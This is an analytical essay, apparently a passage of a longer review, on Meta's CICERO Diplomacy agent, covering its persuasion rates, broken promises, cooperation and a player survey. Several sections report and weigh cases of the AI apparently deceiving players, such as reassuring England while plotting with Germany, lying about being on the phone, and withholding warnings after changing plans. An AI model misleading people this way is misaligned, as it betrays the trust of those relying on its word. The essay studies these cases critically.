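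According to USC Viterbi's account of the study, CICERO is less susceptible to persuasion than people are. The rates support this, since people adopted 21.1% of human suggestions and CICERO adopted 8.6%, but the researchers measured initial orders differently for the two. People typed theirs before any talk began, while CICERO's came from its planner, which revises the plan whenever a message arrives. If an early message changed the plan before the software logged it, the change would not count as persuasion. People may also have typed a rough first idea to get on with the conversation, which would make them look easier to persuade than they were.

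This problem does not affect the main comparison, because the rates at which human players and CICERO persuaded people both depend on initial orders that people typed.

### What CICERO chose to suggest

CICERO proposed whichever of the recipient's plausible moves would help CICERO most, which could have raised or lowered its success rate. A move could be plausible because it was good for the recipient, and such a suggestion should be easier to accept than a demand for a sacrifice.

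They are also more likely to match what the recipient already plans to do. If CICERO suggests Sweden to a player who already planned to go there, it cannot score a success. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't say whether they count that suggestion as an attempt. If they do, each such suggestion lowers CICERO's success rate. People make these suggestions too, so the effect on the gap depends on who makes more of them.

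According to Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO could draft eight versions of a message and predict how the recipient would play after reading each one. If the drafts differed enough in how well CICERO could expect to do, it discarded the worst three and chose at random from the other five. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. In a test of the method, experts favored the message CICERO had kept in 62% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

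This process removes blunders, such as telling a neighbour about an attack on them, but does little to find the most convincing message. Bakhtin and colleagues chose not to always send the top-ranked draft because they wanted to prevent the worst mistakes without restricting the conversation too much.

CICERO's plans also contained moves but no arguments. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited its control over explanations, questions and the strategic release of information. It could decide to ask Germany to enter Sweden, but the language model produced the reason, if any. A person could think about what Germany is afraid of and build a case around that. The model was also weak at explaining complicated moves, so the team trained one of the nonsense filters on faulty justifications. They made these by having a weaker model finish sentences that broke off after words like "because".

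CICERO also did not account for how its messages might affect a relationship later in the game. An experienced player may give a neighbour useful information in 1902, hoping to ask for a favour in 1904. If the neighbour agrees, the study attributes this to the message that asked for the favour, although most of the persuading happened two years earlier.

### Persuasion the study could not detect

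Because the detector looks for particular orders, it provides little information about alliances, which players often agree in general terms before discussing any moves. In one game, CICERO, playing Turkey, told Italy that theirs was the strongest alliance in the game and asked whether Italy would like to work together. The person playing Italy said "Of course!" The detector could not count this agreement because no order had been mentioned.

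Italy was lying. If the researchers had counted agreements like this, they would have credited CICERO with persuading a player who was only pretending to agree. Looking for changed orders avoids this error but misses real changes of mind that appear over several turns, or that lead a player to leave a border undefended instead of making a particular move.

Later research on human games suggests that much useful negotiation is of this less specific kind. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) had a language model label messages from webDiplomacy games for eight tactics, and compared each player's tactics with the supply centres that player gained or lost over the year. Talking about moves had the strongest link with gaining centres, with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Building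 rapport came next at 0.20, and giving reasons, apologising and sharing information about other players were all at about 0.18.

These correlations are modest, and they don't show that the messages caused players to win centres, since players who are doing well have more to offer and more people to talk to. Li and colleagues also found that players who wrote more used more of every tactic, which makes it hard to separate one tactic from another. Still, rapport and apologies were nearly as closely linked to success as talk about moves, and the 24-game study could count them only if they came with a suggested order.

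Counting the messages that the detector ignored would probably favour human players. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe CICERO's communication as more transactional than that of top human players, who put more effort into building alliances. If so, the study may understate the human advantage, and some of the 21.1% success rate may reflect goodwill that players built up in the ignored messages.

### The argument over Tunis

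Meta presented CICERO in 2022 as an agent that "negotiates, persuades, and cooperates with people", and wrote that players often favoured working with it over other humans. Meta gave no figures for persuasion in its announcement, but its team did publish an example from a test game in which CICERO played France and one of the paper's authors played Turkey.

France and Turkey both wanted Tunis, a supply centre on the North African coast. France offered to work with Turkey but said it needed Tunis for now, and Turkey refused. France replied that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead, which Turkey called "impossible targets". France then suggested two moves, from Greece to the Ionian Sea and from the Ionian to the Tyrrhenian Sea, which borders Rome. It said Turkey could take Rome in the autumn and Austria would collapse. Turkey conceded that France was right and called the suggestions "good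 ideas".

Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO changed the other player's mind by proposing moves that would benefit them both. The conversation supports this better than a success rate could, because Turkey first refuses, then objects, and changes position only after CICERO, playing France, answers the objection with a workable route. CICERO could sometimes make an argument that was based on the other player's interests and fitted the position on the board.

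But the team picked this conversation as a success, so it can't show how often CICERO did this. The person playing Turkey had helped build CICERO, presumably knew it was in the game, and had less at stake than a league player trying to win. The published example also leaves out Turkey's orders before and after the conversation. Under the 24-game study's definition, CICERO persuaded Turkey only if Turkey ordered one of the moves France named and had not already planned it. Leaving Tunis to France, which was the point of the argument, would not count.

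## Was CICERO honest, and did players believe it?

Players in the 24-game study marked 14.4% of the messages they received from CICERO as lies, twice the share they marked in messages from other people. Yet the researchers' software detected CICERO breaking promises to people only half as often as it detected people breaking promises to each other. CICERO's messages usually matched the moves it was planning when it wrote them, but its plans changed often, and it had no incentive to warn a player who was relying on an old plan. Meta and its critics disagree about whether this counts as deception.

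### What counts as a lie

Suppose Germany promises England that it will move a fleet to Sweden. If Germany already plans to attack the English in Norway instead, the promise is a lie. If Germany means it but later sends the fleet to Denmark to hold off France, Germany has broken a commitment without lying. If England marks the promise as false, it is a perceived lie, even if Germany keeps it.

Only the sender knows whether a message is a lie, so Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to label their own. The method came from *It Takes Two to Lie*, a 2020 study of games between humans by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues. CICERO could not label its messages, so there is no count of its lies to compare with the count for humans. Jonathan May told USC Viterbi that how much deception the AI was doing was "an important and difficult question", and the study could examine this only through broken commitments.

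Write m for an order that a player has promised and F for the set of that player's final orders. Then

broken commitment = 1 if m ∉ F, and 0 otherwise

The formula doesn't include the sender's intentions, so it treats lies and changes of mind the same way. In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France replied, "Yes, we can do that", marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. In another, England told Germany that it was holding London, also marked the message as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. If those labels were sincere, both players changed their minds after sending the messages.

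### How CICERO could mean a promise and break it

Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta tried to make CICERO's messages match its plans, but the human games it learned from were full of lies. If a player promises to support an army into Holland and then attacks it, a language model trained on that game learns to make friendly promises before hostile moves. To prevent this, the team had to label such a promise with the support it offered, not the attack that followed. They therefore excluded the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest when training the model that inferred each message's intent. They found these turns by estimating how likely a player was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

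Two expert players on Meta's team checked the language model's unfiltered messages in 126 positions and judged 93% of them consistent with CICERO's plan. The figure was 83% for a version of the model that was not given a plan.

A filter then removed drafts that made CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. Brown and colleagues tuned it on five games that an early version of CICERO played against people, in which 20 of 1,013 messages contradicted the plan. The filter rejected 13 of those 20 and about a quarter of the other messages. At those rates, fewer than 1% of the messages that passed would have contradicted the plan.

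All of this ties a message to the plan at the moment of writing. CICERO makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and what it has already promised has little effect on the new one. It chooses the set of orders a that maximises

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is CICERO's expected score, and τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person would give those orders after the same conversation. A promise raises τ for the promised orders. If τ is then 100 times as high for keeping the promise as for breaking it, the second term is higher for keeping it by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. On this scale, an outright win is worth 1 and the average player scores 0.143. CICERO breaks the promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.014.

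Promises about later turns were even less connected to CICERO's plans. The planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves after that. When CICERO agreed to leave a border empty next year, it was writing what a person might write in that position, without having decided to do it.

Nothing in CICERO's design required it to tell players when its plans changed, and its filter against strategic blunders probably made such messages less common. If CICERO had just decided to attack a neighbour it had promised to help, the filter was likely to reject a draft message warning that neighbour. Brown and colleagues compare withholding this information to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not reveal that they are about to play rock.

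### How often CICERO broke its word

The table shows the broken commitments the software found and the messages recipients marked as lies. CICERO did not mark the messages it received.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Marked as lies by the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 162 (7.1%) |
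| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | Not recorded |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.57%) | Not recorded |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more deceptive than CICERO. The broken commitments support this, but they are rare, and the software that found them was not very accurate. Experts checked 4,792 messages, of which the software had flagged 39. They agreed with 20 of those flags and found eight cases it had missed, which gives a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71.

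About half of the flagged cases are therefore probably false alarms. If the software was equally accurate for all senders, correcting for both kinds of error would leave about 38 real cases in CICERO's messages to people and 25 in people's messages to each other. The rates would fall to about 0.5% for CICERO and 1.1% for people, so people would still break their word about twice as often as CICERO.

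The software may not have been equally accurate on CICERO's messages and human messages, though. If 70% of the flags on CICERO's messages were right but only 35% of those on human messages, the gap would disappear. This is possible because the message parser sometimes made errors on very short replies, and CICERO's rules against such replies probably led it to write fewer than people did. The researchers don't report accuracy separately for humans and CICERO, and 39 flags would be too few to measure it well.

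Another problem is that the rates are shares of all messages, including small talk, so a player who makes few promises can have a low rate even if they break most of them. The share of promises each side broke would measure reliability better, but the study doesn't report it.

The software also misses deception that doesn't involve a specific move. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted the 842 lies that players admitted to in Peskov and colleagues' games. Only 286, about a third, were about moves. In others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or withheld information. CICERO could also mislead people in these ways, for example by professing friendship to a neighbour it was about to attack.

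The figures therefore make it unlikely, despite players' suspicions, that CICERO broke specific promises much more often than people did. They don't establish that it was more honest than people.

### Why players doubted CICERO

For every broken commitment the software found in CICERO's messages to people, players marked 19 of its messages as lies, compared with about five for messages between people.

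Players made these judgements during the negotiation, before they could see whether the sender would keep a promise made that turn, so their marks show how much they trusted a message when they read it. A player who had seen CICERO break a promise in an earlier turn had good reason to doubt its next one, and the study doesn't separate this doubt from a general distrust of bots.

CICERO's mistakes probably added to the suspicion. When an ally suggests a move and then objects to it, as CICERO did over Venice in a test game, a player may suspect a trick when the cause is a faulty language model. In the survey after the game, players also rated CICERO's communication as less transparent than people's.

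Players were bad at spotting lies from anyone. In messages between people, senders admitted to 45 lies and recipients marked 162 messages as lies, but only five messages were in both groups. Marking 162 messages at random would have caught about three of the 45 lies.

Players in Peskov and colleagues' all-human games were better at spotting lies but still poor at it, with an F-score of 0.225 compared with about 0.05 for messages between people in the 24-game study. Peskov's earlier games could last a month, which gave players far more time to think about a message than a ten-minute turn does.

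Experts who reviewed messages from four of the 24 games also disagreed with the players. Recipients had marked 289 messages as lies, and the experts considered only five of them lies. This isn't strong evidence that players were too suspicious, because the experts weren't reliable judges of lying either. In the same four games, people had labelled 75 of their own messages as lies, and the experts recognised three. Many lies don't show in the moves, so some of the 284 suspicions that the experts rejected may have been correct.

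The experts' judgements suggest that players had some ability to spot lies. The experts considered 1.7% of the messages that players marked as lies to be actual lies, compared with 0.4% of those that players accepted. But these percentages are based on only 12 lies in total.

Players had good reason to be wary of CICERO, since it could drop a promise by the next message, but they found it much harder to tell which promises it would break.

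### How often people lied to CICERO

People labelled 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies, and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both counts by the 7,395 messages that people sent in total, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. By that measure, people lied to CICERO about six times as often as they lied to each other.

But people sent CICERO more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, so they had more chances to lie to it. The study does not include lie rates per message, but its counts give 5.3% for messages to CICERO (273 of 5,151) and 2.0% for messages to other people (45 of 2,276). Per message, people lied to CICERO a little under three times as often. On average, a player told each copy of CICERO about one lie per game and each other person about a third of one.

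The researchers suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they thought it held no grudges. In the all-human games, though, players labelled about 5% of their messages as lies, close to the rate for messages to CICERO. People may therefore have treated CICERO as they would normally treat an opponent and been unusually honest with the few other humans in the game, perhaps because they had a common enemy.

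This comparison is only rough. Peskov and colleagues made senders choose between true and false, while the 24-game study also let them choose neutral, so they could avoid admitting a lie. Peskov and colleagues also offered $10 to the player with the most successful lies, which may have encouraged lying. But the 24-game study used a broader definition of a lie, which should have raised its measured rates of lying.

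Bakhtin and colleagues explain that CICERO did not assess whether a message was a lie. A false promise could mislead it if keeping the promise looked like a sensible move for the sender, but a promise against the sender's interests would have less effect on its forecast of the sender's moves. The study doesn't report how often people's lies to CICERO worked.

### The dispute over the league

Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO in the 2022 league as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Vice went further, saying that its designers had made it totally honest. In the December 2022 Q&A *We're the Meta AI research team behind CICERO*, MetaAI_Official wrote that CICERO might not follow through on a discussion because its plan could change, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, the expert player on the team, added that it had only "lied" by accident. He said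 the team could see that its messages were sincere when sent and that its plan changed later.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts of the league games and called CICERO "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, so a machine can deceive without having beliefs or intentions. In their view, a commitment is honest only if the player means it when making it and then keeps it.

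In Park and colleagues' main example, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because CICERO had planned the betrayal with Germany before making the promise to England.

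This argument would be nearly conclusive if a person had sent those messages, because someone who plots with Germany and then reassures England almost certainly has the same plan throughout. But CICERO could have had a different plan for each message. In the league, it also used a separate machine for each conversation, which Brown and colleagues say could leave its messages slightly out of date with what other players had told it. The machine writing to England may have been using a plan to defend England while the one writing to Germany was using a plan to attack it.

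The language model could also have failed to follow a hostile plan. Bakhtin and colleagues report that such plans sometimes fell outside what it had learned, because people rarely tell their victims they are about to attack. In that case, a friendly message to England would have been a malfunction, but it would have misled England just as much.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that CICERO may technically have changed its plan between messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. It argues for judging whether the messages and moves together look deceptive and harm another player. It also argues that Park and colleagues ask too much in requiring people to keep every promise. Someone who agrees to share a flat and is then offered a dream job in another town can reasonably pull out, but should say so at once, and CICERO gave no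 such warning.

CICERO's failure to warn is a bigger problem for Meta than its change of plan. CICERO's design let it benefit from a false belief its own message had created, and its filter tended to block messages that would have corrected that belief. This comes close to Park and colleagues' definition of deception, even if every message was sincere when CICERO wrote it. Their stronger claim is that CICERO never intended to keep its promise to England. That depends on what CICERO planned when it made the promise, which the messages alone can't show.

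In another of their examples, CICERO played Austria and attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then turn on Austria. A non-aggression deal lasts for several turns, but CICERO's planner looked only at the current one, so CICERO probably never planned to honour the deal for as long as Russia expected. Its explanation is no more reliable than its promise, since it came from the language model, not the planner.

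Park and colleagues also cite what they call a bald-faced lie. After a technical fault took CICERO out of a game for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest that the lie may have helped CICERO by making it seem human. The excuse was probably one of the invented personal details that Meta's list of blocked words was meant to stop. It shows that CICERO could say false things about itself, but it is weak evidence that it lied strategically.

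The league's transcripts can show that CICERO made a promise and then did something else, and in what order it sent its messages. The public files are too incomplete to establish how often CICERO broke promises across the whole league. According to *diplomacy cicero*, the project's code repository, they include only conversations with players who agreed to their release. Neither Park and colleagues, who give examples, nor Meta's team reports a rate of broken promises.

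Comparing each message with CICERO's plan at the time would show whether the promise to England was sincere. Goff's comment implies that the team could see those plans, but neither Meta's paper nor Park and colleagues' reports such a check for the league games. Based on the tests of the language model, "largely honest" is a fair description of CICERO's promises about the current turn, but it is misleading for alliances and other long-term promises because CICERO had no lasting plan to keep them.

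## Did CICERO cooperate as people do?

CICERO coordinated with other players less often than people did. In the 2022 league, it took part in an average of 2.6 coordinated supports per game, compared with 3.5 for human players. A support counted as coordinated if it backed a move that another player actually made. Talking brought CICERO closer to the human average, but its planner gave little weight to past favours and betrayals, which people use to hold alliances together.

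### Supports in the league

Brown and colleagues counted the supports between players in the 40 league games. They also worked out what the counts would have been if CICERO had played the orders it had planned before each turn's conversation, or if Diplodocus had chosen CICERO's orders. Diplodocus is a bot that Meta's researchers built for no-press Diplomacy, and it ignores messages.

| Average per game | Supports given to other players | Of these, supports for a move | Coordinated supports, given or received | Effective supports, given or received |
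|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO, as it played | 6.875 | 4.075 | 2.600 | 1.475 |
| CICERO's plans before talking | 5.775 | 3.550 | 2.075 | 1.100 |
| Diplodocus | 7.375 | 3.625 | 1.575 | 0.975 |
| Human players | 6.921 | 4.800 | 3.514 | 1.721 |

CICERO and the human players supported other players' units about equally often, just under seven times a game. This total is a poor measure of cooperation, because Diplodocus would have given even more supports without sending any messages. A player can support a neighbour's army where it stands to keep a rival out, and the neighbour doesn't need to know. Supporting a move is harder, because the supporter has to know where the unit is going. Of the supports that people gave to other players, 69% were for moves, compared with 59% of CICERO's and 49% of Diplodocus's.

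A support is effective if the turn would have ended differently had the supporting unit held its place instead. If England supports a French attack on Holland and a German army is defending it, the support may decide the battle. If the German army has already left, France can move in without help and the support has no effect. Brown and colleagues call the effective supports a percentage in their caption, but they also say there that all the numbers are counts per game. The figures for effective supports are almost certainly counts, since 1.475 multiplied by 40 games is exactly 59 supports, and CICERO's other averages also give whole numbers when multiplied by 40.

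Over 40 games, CICERO took part in 104 coordinated supports, while a player at the human average would have taken part in about 141. Chance would be unlikely to explain this gap if the supports were independent, but allies often support each other several turns in a row, which makes the evidence weaker. Brown and colleagues give no margins of error. CICERO took part in 59 effective supports, compared with about 69 for a player at the human average, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

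CICERO therefore seems to have fallen short mostly in supports that made no difference to the result. These supports can still matter to an alliance, because the other player sees that the promised help arrived.

### How much did talking help?

To measure the effect of conversation, Brown and colleagues went back to the start of each turn and had CICERO choose orders before anyone had written a message. They then checked those orders against the moves the other players actually made.

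Suppose CICERO plays England and plans to keep its fleet in Norway. Germany then writes that it is moving into Sweden and asks for support, and CICERO agrees. If both follow through, CICERO's orders include a coordinated support that its earlier plan did not.

On average, conversation raised CICERO's coordinated supports from 2.075 to 2.600 per game. As a share of the gap between its earlier plans and the human figure, that is

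(2.600 − 2.075) / (3.514 − 2.075) = 0.525 / 1.439 ≈ 0.36

or a little over a third. It amounts to 21 extra coordinated supports in 40 games, about one every two games. For effective supports, conversation closed 60% of the gap.

These figures may overstate what each turn's conversation achieved. The other players chose their orders after talking to CICERO, so their moves fitted what it had told them rather than its earlier plan. If nobody had talked, Germany might have made a different move, one that CICERO's earlier plan supported.

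They also leave out the effects of conversations in previous turns. CICERO normally took old messages into account, so a deal made in spring about the autumn could already be part of its plan when the autumn turn began. The positions on the board also reflected earlier negotiations.

Diplodocus provides a comparison with a player that never reads messages. CICERO's 2.600 is just over halfway from Diplodocus's 1.575 to the human average. Conversation can't explain all of the difference between the two bots, because Diplodocus's training also assumed that players choose their orders independently, while CICERO's allowed for players who coordinate.

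### Did people prefer CICERO as a partner?

CICERO had about a quarter fewer coordinated supports than the human average, even though it scored twice as well as its average opponent and so usually had more units that could give or receive support. Meta wrote in its 2022 announcement that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants", but if this had been the general pattern, CICERO should have at least matched the human average.

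CICERO's success may explain some of the shortfall. Players have good reason to unite against whoever is ahead, and a strong power needs less help. Comparing CICERO with human players who had the same number of centres would show how much this mattered, but Brown and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Players can also cooperate without supporting each other's units. For example, two players who agree to leave their border empty can both send their armies elsewhere. The league figures don't back Meta's claim as a general statement, though some players may well have preferred CICERO to a neighbour who hardly wrote to them. Players in the 24-game study were somewhat less likely to agree that they could make plans with the bots than with other players.

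The counts of coordinated supports also combine help given with help received, so they can't show whether CICERO repaid its allies. It could have helped people as often as they helped each other and received less in return, or the other way round.

### Why players repay favours and punish betrayal

Many deals in Diplomacy require one player to help the other first. Suppose England supports a German fleet into Sweden this year, hoping Germany will support an English landing in Belgium next year. Once Germany has Sweden, the rules don't require it to return the favour.

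Germany may return it anyway because it wants more help later, fears what England will do if it refuses, or worries that France and Russia will hear about the refusal and stop making deals. League players could not carry a reputation from one game to the next because usernames were hidden, but a single game was long enough for a reputation to matter.

A simple calculation shows why the fear of revenge is important. Let g be what Germany would gain by attacking England now, and h the value of the help that England would otherwise give it later. Let c be the cost to Germany if England takes revenge, beyond the cost of England's ordinary self-defence, and p the probability that England does so. Germany does better by staying loyal if

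h + p · c > g

Suppose the attack would gain two centres, England's future help is worth one, and Germany would lose three to revenge. Loyalty is then better if the chance of revenge is more than one in three, so Germany does better to attack if it is sure that England will not take revenge. On the last turn of a league game, h and c are both zero, so only conscience would stop Germany from attacking.

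Revenge seldom helps the player who takes it. If England spends the rest of the game attacking Germany, it will probably lose centres to France. The prospect of revenge is useful, though, because it makes Germany hesitate to betray England. *on the diplomacy ai*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about CICERO's results, describes human reactions to betrayal as ranging from a shrug to spending the rest of the game making sure the traitor loses. It argues that not knowing which reaction to expect does much to deter players from betraying each other.

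### How past favours and betrayals affected CICERO

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not consider how its messages might affect its relationship with a player later in the game. Meta, however, said in its announcement that CICERO could work out that it would later need a particular player and "craft a strategy to win that person's favor".

CICERO's estimates of its future score had the same limitation, because the model that produced them never received any messages. The model may have learned from its practice games that attacking a neighbour usually has a downside. But it had no information about whether CICERO had promised to leave that neighbour alone, so it could not adjust its estimates for the anger that a broken promise might cause.

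CICERO's slight preference for human-like orders could favour returning an ally's help or punishing a traitor, since people do both, but it was as weak here as it was for keeping promises. Even if people were 100 times as likely to choose revenge as some other set of orders, the preference would give revenge an advantage of only about 0.014, while finishing with six centres instead of five adds about 0.06 to a player's score in an evenly balanced game under the league's scoring. CICERO would therefore normally have taken the extra centre rather than punish the traitor.

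An ally had less reason to be loyal to CICERO than to a person, because CICERO did not treat past help as a favor it had to return. Past help could lead CICERO to predict friendly moves from that ally, which might make CICERO more likely to keep cooperating. But it chose new orders each turn, and a better opportunity elsewhere could easily outweigh everything the ally had done.

This did not rule out long alliances. In a test game against one of the researchers, CICERO played Austria and persuaded Italy to join it against Turkey. Italy said it would need Austria's help in 1902, and CICERO replied, "Of course, happy to do that!" Meta's website for CICERO also describes an alliance between Austria and Italy that survived a delay. Italy turned back to guard against France, and when France did not attack, CICERO and Italy resumed their plans against Turkey. Attacking Turkey still suited both,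 so neither needed to feel obliged to the other.

CICERO could also fight back in a way that looked just like retaliation to the attacker, though it wasn't motivated by revenge. It predicted that a player who had recently attacked would attack again, and it defended itself if that looked worthwhile. If the attacker later offered a good deal, or a better target came up elsewhere, CICERO would probably stop fighting when an angry person might continue.

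### What players saw

*Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* (Pradeep, 2022) quotes Andrew Goff of Meta's team as saying that many people soften their approach or become motivated by revenge, but CICERO never does. He called it ruthless in carrying out its strategy, but "not ruthless in a way that annoys or frustrates other players".

Goff knew the game and the bot very well, and his description fits CICERO's design, but it is still the impression of an expert who helped build the system. Neither Meta's paper nor its supplement reports how often CICERO or people took revenge, so "never" is stronger than the published evidence supports. His remark about annoyance is harder to accept, because a player who has lost two centres to a supposed ally may not care whether the ally was angry.

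*on the diplomacy ai* reports a similar pattern in a filmed game between one person and six bots. The person, playing Russia, at first treated the bots like human opponents. From about 1904 he started to ask what a bot would do, and his position improved. The essay concludes that the bots retaliated for an earlier betrayal much less than people would. They sometimes threatened to hand their centres to another player as punishment, but according to the essay these threats were mostly empty. CICERO's language model had learned from people who made such threats, while its planner had little reason to carry them out.

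This is one commentator's interpretation of one game, and the game includes a possible exception to the idea that players could betray CICERO without consequences. Earlier in the game, Russia moved into Galicia, which it had agreed with Austria to leave empty, and the war that followed nearly destroyed Russia. According to the essay, the move probably caused the war, though Austria might have attacked anyway.

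Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to CICERO because it held no grudges, but this is also an interpretation. Players labelled their lies but did not give reasons for them, and none of the survey statements the researchers list is about grudges or revenge. Players may instead have felt less guilty about deceiving a machine.

The researchers left tracking relationships between players to a later study, and neither they nor Meta's team report how often players returned favours. The orders from their games could be used to test this directly. Whenever one player supported another's move, researchers could check whether the recipient gave support back over the next two or three turns, then compare this with similar pairs in which nobody had helped first. Allies with a common enemy would often support each other anyway, so it would be most useful to learn whether earlier help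 made more difference to people than to CICERO.

Researchers could test for revenge by looking at players who have just been betrayed. They could use CICERO's planner to estimate which orders would serve each player best, then count how often the player attacked the traitor when another choice was clearly better. Goff's observation implies that people would do this much more often than CICERO would.

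### Was it a weakness not to hold grudges?

Forgetting a betrayal can be a great advantage, because two players who keep fighting each other are easy targets for their neighbours, and an early enemy may be the only available ally later. Meta's website gives an example in which CICERO, playing Germany, was at war with France. France had taken Munich from Germany but now faced an attack from Italy in the south. When France asked for peace, CICERO demanded Munich back and the safety of Holland. France wanted Liverpool in return, and a promise that Germany would not attack London. CICERO accepted, and France agreed to leave Munich in the autumn.

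Many people would have taken the same deal, since it returned a lost centre and freed Germany's armies, though a resentful player might have refused and lost the chance to end the war. Meta chose the example, and the published conversation ends before either side has to keep its word. The exchange shows that CICERO could make peace with an enemy, but not that it did so more readily than people.

The counterargument is that a player known not to take revenge invites attack. In the calculation above, p falls towards zero, and Germany no longer has to worry about England's anger. The danger grows late in the game, when there is less future cooperation to lose and a betrayal is more likely to benefit the betrayer.

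How much CICERO was hurt by not taking revenge depends on what its opponents knew. League players, who did not know about the bot, would have expected it to react to betrayal as a person might. *on the diplomacy ai* calls the bots free riders because other people's willingness to take revenge protected CICERO, which did not have to use its own armies to maintain that reputation. The essay argues that the best approach in a single anonymous game is to make others expect strong retaliation and then usually not carry it out. People find this difficult because they want to follow through when angry and may not sound convincing when calm.

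The protection should weaken once players recognise the bot and learn how it behaves. Designers could then make retaliation automatic, as the essay says some older programs did in the strategy game Civilization. This would deter attacks, but the program would sometimes have to fight a damaging war it could have avoided.

Players in the 24-game study were much better placed to exploit CICERO than the league players were, especially if they had met it before. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report whether people betrayed it more often as they came to recognise it, or whether the players who did so gained centres. CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games, so any advantage people found in its lack of grudges was rarely enough to beat it.

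## What was it like to negotiate with CICERO?

Players who filled in the survey after the 24-game study found CICERO less open than the humans in the same games, and few enjoyed talking with it. Its messages were usually friendly and made sense individually, but getting a reply to a counteroffer, or a reason when CICERO changed plans, was harder.

### The players' survey

Wongkamjan and colleagues had players rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5. The table shows numbers of answers, calculated from the percentages they published. Six of the seven statements received 42 answers each. "Disagreed" combines ratings of 1 and 2, and "agreed" combines 4 and 5.

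| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Disagreed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy talking with the AIs | 6 | 16 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 52% | 14% |
| I was able to make plans with the AIs | 9 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 52% | 29% |
| I was able to make plans with other players | 3 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 31% | 33% |
| AI players communicated transparently | 5 | 11 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 38% | 17% |
| Human players communicated transparently | 3 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 21% | 45% |
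| I am able to identify all AIs | 4 | 10 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 33% | 29% |

The enjoyment result looks bad for CICERO, but no statement covered talking with the human players, so there is no baseline. Players had ten minutes a turn to handle six conversations and mark every message as true or false, which could make any conversation a chore. Most had also just lost to CICERO, which may have made their answers more negative.

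The gap in transparency is better evidence. Nineteen players called the humans transparent, and seven called the AIs transparent. The researchers don't report how many players said both. The evidence is weakest if none did, but even then chance would produce a gap this wide only about 3% of the time, assuming each answer came from a different person.

The answers about planning are less clear. Twelve players said they could make plans with the AIs and 14 said they could with other players, but 22 said they could not plan with the AIs, compared with 13 for other players. Some people may have counted the AIs among the "other players". Each player also had three to five copies of CICERO to plan with, but only one to three humans.

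The seventh statement was "I am really good at Diplomacy." Wongkamjan and colleagues list 25 answers to it, but their percentages add up to only 84%. The percentages for the first four ratings fit a total of 24 answers, which would mean that 25% of players gave the top rating, not 9% as printed. Either way, between half and two-thirds of those who answered thought they were really good.

With 42 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 28% for the share who enjoyed talking with the AIs and about 38% to 67% for the share who did not. These intervals account only for chance. The players were volunteers from Diplomacy forums who knew they would meet a bot. They filled 69 seats, so many seats may have produced no answers, and anyone who played twice may have answered twice. The survey is reasonable evidence that these players found CICERO less transparent than people, but it can't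 show what share of Diplomacy players would dislike talking to it. Players who didn't know about the bot might have answered quite differently. Claes de Graaff, the league player who learned weeks later that he had lost to a machine, had found the conversation genuine.

The survey also invited written comments, which might have explained the ratings, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't quote any.

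### Three conversations

The appendix to the 24-game study includes a conversation in which France and Germany discuss how to work together against England. Germany asks France to talk about their moves because "it's very hard to coordinate with silence". France replies that it is "all ears", suggests that Germany could take Norway and asks about its plans. Germany says it is moving from Sweden to Norway and proposes that both players keep their armies away from their shared border. France says it will stay in Belgium because it can't fight both Germany and England. Germany then recommends that France move from Marseilles to Spain, and France thanks it.

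By the end, each player knows a little about what the other is doing, but they have no joint plan. Neither offers to support the other's units, and they barely discuss how England might respond. France says that support from Helgoland Bight should make the attack on Norway work, but Helgoland Bight doesn't border Norway, so a fleet there could not support the move. Germany doesn't point this out. It also hides that it would rather move into the Ruhr, part of the border area it has just offered to leave empty.

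Wongkamjan and colleagues don't identify which player was CICERO, and both possibilities are equally plausible. Germany seems frustrated and France cheerful, which could suggest that Germany was the human and France the bot. But France also calls Germany "mate", urges it to "do better this turn" and suggests using the additional time, which sounds like a person losing patience. The conversation is a good example of shallow negotiation, but readers can't use it as evidence against CICERO without knowing who wrote what.

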